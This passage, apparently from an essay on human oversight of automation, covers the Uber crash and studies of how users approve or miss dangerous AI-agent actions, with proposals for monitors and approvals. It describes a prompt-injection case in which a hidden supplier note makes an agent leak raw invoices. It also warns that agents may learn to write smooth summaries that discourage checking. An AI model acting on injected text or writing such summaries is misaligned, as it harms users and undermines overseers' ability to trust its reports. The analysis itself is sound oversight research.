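Regaining control also takes more than a first movement. Liang and colleagues count a takeover from the first deliberate input, typically when the steering wheel turns more than two degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10%. A driver can do either before understanding the situation. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that people need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before taking over, which is far longer than any warning a car could give about a sudden obstacle.

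### The operator in the Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put an operator behind the wheel to watch the road and intervene. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
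| 5.6 seconds | The system detects Herzberg but doesn't recognise a pedestrian |
| 1.2 seconds | It calculates that a collision is imminent, then waits one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless hard braking |
| 0.2 seconds | It sounds an alert and starts to slow the car |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator takes the wheel |

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a phone. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The alert came far too late to help an operator who wasn't already watching the road. An alert 5.6 seconds before impact would have left twice the average take-over time in the driving experiments.

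The contributing causes listed by the NTSB included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of adequate measures against complacency. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one some months before the crash, and managers rarely reviewed the video from inside the cars. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's own system was driving. In simulations of 20 variations of the crash, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

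A rule requiring a human operator would not have prevented Herzberg's death, because the car already had one. Working automatic brakes, an earlier alert or a check on whether the operator was watching might each have saved her.

### Why attention and skill fade

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial plants and aircraft, that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask those people to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Even a motivated person can't pay close attention to a display for much more than half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Operators who rarely control the process by hand also lose the skill to do so, and an emergency usually requires more skill than normal operation.

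Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than its user can read them, so the user falls back on shortcuts. Developers may treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests, both of which are forms of automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. If companies train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agents may learn to write smooth summaries that discourage checking.

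Critics could reply that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to approve an action in the middle of a plan. This difference is real, but theirs is a position paper with no new experiment, and some of the evidence it cites for lost skills comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot. There is stronger evidence that users of agents stop paying attention than that they lose the ability to oversee.

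### What people approve when agents ask

In August 2026 Anthropic began making automatic review the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. Previously, the agent by default asked the user before running commands or changing files. Under the new default, a classifier model checks these actions instead, sorting them into safe and risky.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the researchers replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while a classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

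The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a change to its product. The decline within sessions is consistent with habitual approval, but testers might also have clicked faster towards the end because they were bored.

Ordinary users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, since most commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests they do engage when a request is about the direction of the work. However, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

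Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring and intervening, but acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks that need more correction. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing context or corrections, so the figures don't show how often users stopped something dangerous.

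Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the share was still 61%. Knowing about security incidents didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of one, 70% often approved without close review, compared with 43% of the others. These are self-reports from volunteers, and Wu and colleagues don't claim that awareness causes carelessness.

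### When the prompt leaves out what matters

Even an attentive user can approve a harmful action if the approval request doesn't show the harm. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request shows the user that the file contains the raw invoices.

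They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 for each. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
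| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Showing people more information helped considerably, but it roughly doubled the time per decision. The last change, from a log to a statement of the consequence, may also have helped, but the sample was too small to rule out no effect. When the harm depended on a chain of earlier steps, people using either of these two prompts approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

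Poor prompts also cause trouble outside the laboratory. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do to their files. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

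*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which people without a software background did better than Anthropic's testers. The 113 participants supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which overreached by going beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on every action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions. For a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. That group blocked 53.9% of the seven, so receiving fewer prompts didn't make people noticeably stricter, at least in a session of about 11 minutes.

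The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% probably has several causes, including differences in tasks and participants. Another likely cause is how often participants had a problem to catch. Yan's participants saw an excessive action in more than a third of cases, and half of the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command in a long run of ordinary ones. Real use is closer to Anthropic's experiment in this respect, so short experiments with many bad requests may make human approval look more reliable than it is.

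### Blame without control

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person with limited control over an automated system can take the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. Elish's cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

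The Uber crash partly fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The operator could have braked, and so had some control, but Uber had chosen the delay, the late alert and the use of a single operator.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies and finds that people can't perform many of the oversight functions assigned to them. It also finds that the policies make flawed algorithms easier to adopt by giving a false sense of security. Green proposes that agencies be required to justify their use of an algorithm, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews the decision.

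Saghafian and colleagues also found that responsibility ends up with the operator even as the operator becomes less involved and understands less. By this reasoning, an approval step can be worse than having none, because a company that relies on a user who refuses one dangerous command in seven may neglect other protections and still be able to say that the user agreed.

### The case for mandatory approval and stop functions

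Supporters of mandatory approval can point out that developers and users tend to drop optional safeguards. Few Model Context Protocol clients, for example, ever supported sampling and its recommended human review. Users of coding agents turn off approval prompts when they can, and their files are sometimes damaged as a result. A requirement would at least stop a company from removing the approval step to make its product feel faster.

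Yan's results also favour asking people to approve each action. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the excessive behaviour than the people who were asked to approve every action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Yan added participants to this group after random assignment had ended, which makes the comparison less reliable. Still, it gives no evidence that ordinary users protect themselves better by setting rules in advance.

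But requiring a human to approve every action is a poor rule. In long sessions, it creates the conditions in which Anthropic's testers refused only about 5% of dangerous commands. Users who can't turn off the prompts can still click through them, as one participant describes doing in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests.

A mandatory stop function is easier to defend, because nobody has to do anything until they need it. It also suits how experienced users already work. But it can't stop an action that finishes before anyone notices, and the brake pedal in the Uber car was useless while the operator was looking at a phone.

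### The case for limits, monitoring and reversible actions

Critics of mandatory human approval would rather restrict what an agent can do, have software check its actions, and make mistakes easy to undo. Anthropic argues that a rule requiring people to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants regulators to ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene effectively. Anthropic sells agents and benefits from fewer interruptions, but its experiment supports the narrower claim that routine prompts catch little.

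The same data suggest that a second, human check might add little. The testers refused only six dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands instead of 937. Hossain and colleagues also tested an automatic monitor that traces where each file's contents came from. When the monitor could block actions, the share of unsafe effects that one agent carried out fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

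Automatic checks also fail. Willison, an independent software developer, agrees that constant confirmation doesn't work but notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Yan built a tool that used a language model to sort other tools by their consequences. In Yan's simulation, a rule banning a category of action failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

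Strict limits are more dependable but take work to maintain. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a sandbox needs new configuration for each capability the agent gains. Backups can reverse some mistakes, such as deleting a folder, but not sending an email that the recipient has already read.

The evidence best supports requiring human approval for some actions but not others. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which an agent runs scientific computing jobs. The agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, where a change could alter its own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

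A standard could likewise require approval only for actions that are hard to undo. In Anthropic's usage data, 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 actions would ask for approval about four times. A model classified the actions, and other kinds of work could involve many more irreversible ones. But with four requests, a person would have time for the fuller kind of prompt that worked best in Hossain and colleagues' study, which took about half a minute each. Similarly, 65% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' study asked for a check-in before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code.

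### Oversight as a job for trained staff

Most of these studies tested users whose main task was not oversight. Gaube and colleagues instead propose dividing oversight among several layers of designated staff. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects individual reports as they appear, a system designer watches for declining accuracy over many patients, and a compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. This gives the radiologist a backup that a single user with an approval button lacks. If the radiologist misses an error, the designer may still notice the pattern, though too late for the first patients.

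Mitchell and colleagues suggest keeping overseers effective through breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without AI. They would also separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. Another of their proposals is for employers to plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the overseer catches. This may matter more, because the other measures would have helped little in Tempe unless Uber had also checked on its operators.

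Neither framework includes a trial showing that it reduces harm, and individual users or small companies may not be able to afford trained staff. Planting errors to test workers is also a form of surveillance, and workers may learn to spot the planted errors but miss real ones.

Even so, a catch rate is verifiable, unlike "adequate supervision". A standards committee could require overseers to catch at least 90% of planted errors under working conditions. An overseer would have to catch 29 planted errors in a row to demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, by the arithmetic used earlier for steering faults. An employer whose staff caught only one in seven would have to redesign the job or stop counting their oversight as a safeguard.
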